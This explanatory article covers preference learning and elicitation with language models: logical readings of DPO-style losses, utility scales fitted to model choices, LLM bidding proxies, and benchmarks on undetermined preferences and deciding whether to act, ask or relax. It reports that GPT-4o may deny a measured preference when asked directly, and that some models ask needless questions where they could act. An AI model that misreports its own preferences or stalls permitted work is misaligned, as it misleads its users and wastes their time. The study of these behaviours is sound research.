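Developers collect the same kind of answer to train language models. A person picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and the developers store the prompt with the chosen and rejected responses. In one safety dataset, one prompt is a question about whether drinking brake fluid will kill you. The rejected response only says no, while the chosen one adds that brake fluid can be extremely dangerous and lists the symptoms. The record doesn't include the person's reason, so they may have wanted the warning, the extra detail or simply a longer answer.

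*Direct preference alignment* is a family of methods that train a model on such pairs using a *loss function*, whose value training is meant to reduce. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, translate these functions into formulas. W means that the winner is a valid output of the model, and L means that the loser is. They treat the probability the model gives each response as the probability of the corresponding proposition, so multiplication becomes "and", and 1 − p becomes "not".

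One of these methods, ORPO, compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds are p / (1 − p). If we leave out a scaling constant and a separate term that rewards the winner on its own, the translation takes three steps:

1. Divide the winner's odds by the loser's. The result is p(W)(1 − p(L)) / p(L)(1 − p(W)).
2. Translate each half. The top becomes W ∧ ¬L, and the bottom becomes L ∧ ¬W.
3. Combine them into one formula, L → W, with the condition that exactly one of W and L is true.

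Suppose the model gives the winner a probability of 0.5 and the loser 0.2. The table shows how ORPO and a related method, CPO, count the four possible cases.

| Winner valid | Loser valid | Probability | ORPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.4 | for | for |
| no | yes | 0.1 | against | against |
| yes | yes | 0.1 | ignored | for and against |
| no | no | 0.4 | ignored | ignored |

Under ORPO's condition, the formula is true with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, about 0.22. CPO uses the same formula but requires only that at least one response be valid, so its probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The translation shows that the two methods differ only in which cases they count, although their equations look quite different.

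The formula L → W is a material conditional about the model's outputs, meaning that if the loser (L) is acceptable, so is the winner (W). This is weaker than a strict preference. Suppose people pick response A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices contradict each other as strict preferences, but the corresponding conditionals, B → A, C → B and A → C, are consistent. Together they mean that the model should accept all three responses or none.

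Transitive choices can also cause problems. Another method, SimPO, aims for the same fixed margin between every winner and its loser. Richardson and colleagues treat this margin as the output of an imaginary second model, but that fails if the data include A over B, B over C and A over C, because A would have to be ahead of C by both one margin and two.

ORPO's ratio only measures the winner's odds relative to the loser's, so training can reduce this part of the loss while making the winner less likely. If the winner's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the loser's from 0.2 to 0.01, the ratio of their odds rises from 4 to 11. The separate term in ORPO's full loss works against this.

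The best-known method, DPO, adds a frozen reference model. Its formula is equivalent to two conditionals:

- If the reference model accepts the winner and the trained model accepts the loser, the trained model should accept the winner as well.
- If the reference model accepts the winner but not the loser, the trained model shouldn't accept the loser.

Richardson and colleagues find these reasonable, but they think DPO's rule for choosing which cases to count is hard to justify from first principles. They calculate that up to 4.3 billion losses of this general form are possible. In a small trial of four new ones, the best one won 52 percent of comparisons with CPO, so the translation has so far been more useful for explaining training methods than for improving them.

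### Fitting a utility scale to forced choices

Researchers can also put the questions to the language model itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and tested 23 models on pairs of them. They asked the models "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because 500 descriptions make 124,750 possible pairs, they used a procedure that selected the most informative ones. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because the order can affect the choice.

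They then fitted a utility to each description. In their model, the utility of x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. For example, if fish-white has an average of 2, fish-red has an average of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model chooses fish-white about 84 percent of the time.

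The averages are numbers, so they put all 500 descriptions on a single scale whatever the answers were. The scale is therefore not evidence that a model's preferences are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues tested coherence by checking how well the fitted utilities predicted choices, and the predictions improved as models got larger. They also looked for cycles among groups of three descriptions. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1 percent of the time, which is good evidence that their preferences are transitive.

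The evidence for completeness is much weaker. The researchers measured it by how decisively a model chose, but a person who finds two options equally good has complete preferences without being decisive. The method also can't detect when a model is unable to compare two options. A model that always answers "A" picks each option half the time when the options are shown in both orders. A truly indifferent model does the same, and a model that can't compare the options might too, so the method assigns the options equal utilities in all three cases.

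The descriptions raise the problem of lifting again. "You receive a pet parrot" is true in many outcomes, including some in which the recipient is allergic to feathers. The fitted number measures the model's response to the sentence, but it doesn't show whether that response reflects the best case, the worst case or a typical one.

The most striking result from Mazeika and colleagues is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated this rate from curves fitted to the utilities of different numbers of lives, and they note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time, so the utilities only partly predict what the models choose.

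### Letting a language model ask the questions

Pairwise questions are slow because each answer gives only one comparison. An open question can bring out several preferences at once, and a language model can estimate the rest using general information about people. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated auctions in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*. Each auction had three bidders and six items, such as tablets, styluses and headphones, which make 64 possible bundles. Each bidder had a separate program, called a proxy, that questioned them and bid on their behalf.

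The classical proxy first asks whether the bidder is happy with a particular bundle at its current price. If the bidder prefers another bundle, the proxy asks how much that bundle is worth, then removes one item at a time and asks again. Suppose a bidder values a tablet, a stylus and headphones at $400. If the value stays at $400 without the headphones but falls without the stylus, the proxy drops the headphones and records the tablet with the stylus. This method identifies exactly which items matter, but it requires many questions.

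Huang and colleagues measured efficiency as the total value the bidders received, as a share of the highest possible total.

| Proxy | Interactions per bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Classical | 10 |
| Language model choosing the same kinds of question | about 10 |
| Language model that also guesses the values of other bundles | 4 |
| The same, with one open question at the start | 2 |

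The best design needed a fifth as many interactions as the classical one. The second row shows that using a language model to choose the questions made little difference, and that the saving came from guessing. Guesses can be wrong, so the proxy reduced each one by a quarter to avoid bidding too much. The researchers also built a hybrid that switched to the classical method after ten rounds. It was ahead of the classical proxy for most of the process, but needed about ten more interactions to learn a bidder's values exactly.

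GPT-4o mini played all 27 bidders, with no human participants, and also powered the proxies, which probably made the bidders' values easier to guess than real people's. A model from another company gave similar values from the same bidder descriptions, so the descriptions were at least clear. The simulated bidders had a dollar value for every bundle, but a real bidder may have no value in mind for some bundles, and a proxy that guesses will fill those gaps without anyone noticing.

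The same risk arises when a language model turns sentences into formulas. Suppose Diner B says, "I'd like fish with white wine, but red if I have meat." A model could easily write the three rows of Diner A's network, with fish above meat as the first row. Those rows imply fish-red ≻ meat-red, which B never said and doesn't believe. The program can catch the error by asking B to confirm a few comparisons that follow from the rows but weren't in the sentence.

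Researchers could use the same method to test whether people's choices fit CP-nets at all. They would need more than four dinners, because most rankings of four dinners fit some acyclic CP-net, so most people who answered at random would pass.

### When no answer follows

A program that relies on a language model also requires the model to detect when the stated preferences don't determine the answer to a question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models have since appeared, so the scores don't describe the best ones now available.

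In one test, the models read a ranking of single items and had to say which of two bundles the person preferred. Suppose someone ranks sushi first, then burgers, jambalaya and tiramisu. Sushi with jambalaya is better than burgers with tiramisu, because each item in the first bundle can be paired with a worse one in the second. But the ranking doesn't settle whether sushi with tiramisu is better than burgers with jambalaya, because the first bundle has both the best item and the worst.

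The models were almost always right when an answer followed from the stated preferences, but when none followed, no model recognised this more than 20 percent of the time. At least 80 percent of the answers instead chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle contained only one item and the other contained more than 20. This is the shortcut for the all-some lift, which suits someone who will pick one item from a set, but here the person gets everything in the bundle.

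The models rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. When the researchers also gave credit for answers that stated the assumption, scores rose by at most 17 percentage points. When the researchers described a person choosing a meal instead of listing symbols, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B still almost never identified an undetermined comparison, although they got every determined one right.

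The wording of the prompt may have contributed. The models could answer "Can't decide" if there was "no preference", but a person may well prefer one bundle to another even if a ranking of single items doesn't reveal it.

In another test, the models read up to 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to say which of two items was preferred. In some cases a chain of nine comparisons determined the answer, and in others no chain connected the two items. The researchers asked the question both in open-ended form and as multiple choice, with "not enough information to decide" as an option. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 150 comparisons.

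| Model | Chain exists, open | Chain exists, multiple choice | No chain, open | No chain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 10 | 97 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The first column shows that GPT-5.2 usually stopped searching too early and reported a gap whether or not there was one, so it seems excellent at recognising gaps if judged only on questions with no chain. When the question was open-ended, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a preference even where there was a gap. It mostly decided by counting how many other items each of the two beat, which isn't a valid reason to prefer either. Multiple choice corrected this but made it miss two thirds of the chains it had found before. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved without missing more chains. A fair test therefore has to include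 both questions with a chain and questions without one.

The researchers found a similar trade-off in problems that combine several people's preferences. In one, the models had to match two groups of 30 people so that no two people from different groups would both be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. Sometimes no such matching exists. When the prompt allowed an empty answer, GPT-OSS-120B reported this in 97 percent of the impossible cases, but in every case where a matching existed, it failed to produce one.

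Writing code removed the mistakes that came from long lists but didn't fix the models' errors on undetermined bundle questions. They got every one of these wrong because they wrote their assumption into the program. A system that passes preferences to an exact solver runs the same risk, because the solver can't detect a gap in the preferences that the model has already filled.

### Acting, asking and relaxing

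Recognising a gap is only part of the job, since a program can often act despite it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, published in October, tested whether models can tell when a gap matters. Their rules are:

- *Act* if some option is acceptable under every completion of the preferences.
- *Ask* if each completion has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable under all of them.
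- *Relax* a constraint if nothing satisfies the request, by proposing the smallest permitted change.

The same rules apply to uncertainty about how to combine several people's preferences. In one example, four residents choose an apartment together.

| Resident | Apartments, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |

Unless a task says otherwise, the group chooses the apartment whose worst ranking by any resident is best. With these rankings, that is apartment 1, which nobody ranks below third. Li and colleagues turned the example into six tasks, in three pairs.

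| Task | Right response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resident 1's order for apartments 1 and 3 is missing | Act: apartment 1 | Nobody puts it below third either way |
| Resident 1's order for apartments 1 and 2 is missing | Ask resident 1 | The best choice is whichever of the two resident 1 prefers |
| The rule may be lowest total of positions or most first places | Act: apartment 4 | Both rules choose it |
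| The original rule is also possible | Ask which rule applies | The original rule chooses apartment 1 |
| Rent up to 10,000, commute up to 18 minutes | Act: apartment 3 | It is the only one that meets both limits |
| Rent up to 7,000, commute up to 18 minutes | Relax a limit | No apartment meets both, but apartment 3 does if the rent limit rises to 10,000 |

In the first two tasks, the same resident has left out one comparison between adjacent items in the ranking. A model that always asks about missing information gets the first task wrong.

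The main test had 720 groups of six such tasks, covering apartments, meetings, object allocation and two-sided matching. Exact solvers computed the correct decisions. The first two columns of results show each model's accuracy, and the last two show its error rates on the two kinds of task.

| Model | Decisions right | All six in a group right | Errors when it should act | Errors when it should ask or relax |
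|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.57% | 65.00% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.50% | 60.69% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.25% | 44.4% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B got 83.54 percent of decisions right, and a few of its errors were replies that hit a length limit.

GPT-6 Astra's score is lower for whole groups than for single decisions, as expected. If a model gets each decision right 92.57 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get six in a row right about 63 percent of the time. Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it should have acted. It recognised every request that was impossible to satisfy but failed to act on about 18 percent of the matching requests that were possible.

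This is nearly the reverse of the August result, where models mostly answered questions they should have left open. Both the models and the tasks were different, however. The October prompts asked the model to choose among acting, asking and relaxing, which may encourage it to intervene, much as the multiple-choice option made Claude Sonnet 4.5 report gaps that weren't there. A needless question about a dinner order takes only a few seconds to answer. But an assistant that asked such questions while handling hundreds of small decisions a day would soon become tiresome, and its owner might stop reading them.

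### How the required answer format changes the result

Li and colleagues also counted how many responses were *fully correct*, meaning they had the right decision and an acceptable action, question or repair. Only 50.79 percent of GPT-6 Astra's responses met this standard, but that figure greatly understates the model's performance. It correctly chose to relax a constraint in all 720 cases that called for it, yet none of these responses passed, because the checker required the resulting action in a particular field and the original instructions didn't consistently explain this.

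The researchers then gave three models the same 2,160 tasks with three sets of instructions. The second set specified the required fields in JSON, a standard data format. The third also required evidence, such as the best action under each completion. Each cell shows the percentage of right decisions, followed by the percentage of fully correct responses.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
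|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.59 / 50.79 | 85.74 / 32.18 | 92.08 / 50.83 |
| Explicit format | 94.58 / 94.40 | 90.56 / 87.13 | 95.79 / 95.79 |
| Explicit format and evidence | 97.59 / 97.45 | 94.21 / 91.81 | 96.99 / 96.99 |

Most of the content failures disappeared, so they had largely been failures to guess the format. More surprisingly, the decisions also improved. On a separate set of tasks, the researchers matched selected surface features within each pair so a model couldn't use them as clues. Astra got both decisions right in 44 percent of the preference pairs with the original instructions and in 98 percent with the explicit format.

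One likely reason is that a detailed format leads the model through the problem. Once a model has listed the best action under each completion, it needs little more reasoning to decide whether one action suits them all. Reminding the models that they could intervene made little difference once the format was clear. Giving them four complete answers to choose from helped Astra and Gemini but reduced Claude's share of right decisions from 90.56 to 83.43 percent.

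In a final test, the models had to ask a question or propose a repair, wait for a reply and then act. Astra completed 99.07 percent of these tasks. Gemini did badly, mainly because it wrapped 501 of its 540 first responses in code formatting marks. The checker accepted only bare JSON, so it rejected those responses and never sent a reply.
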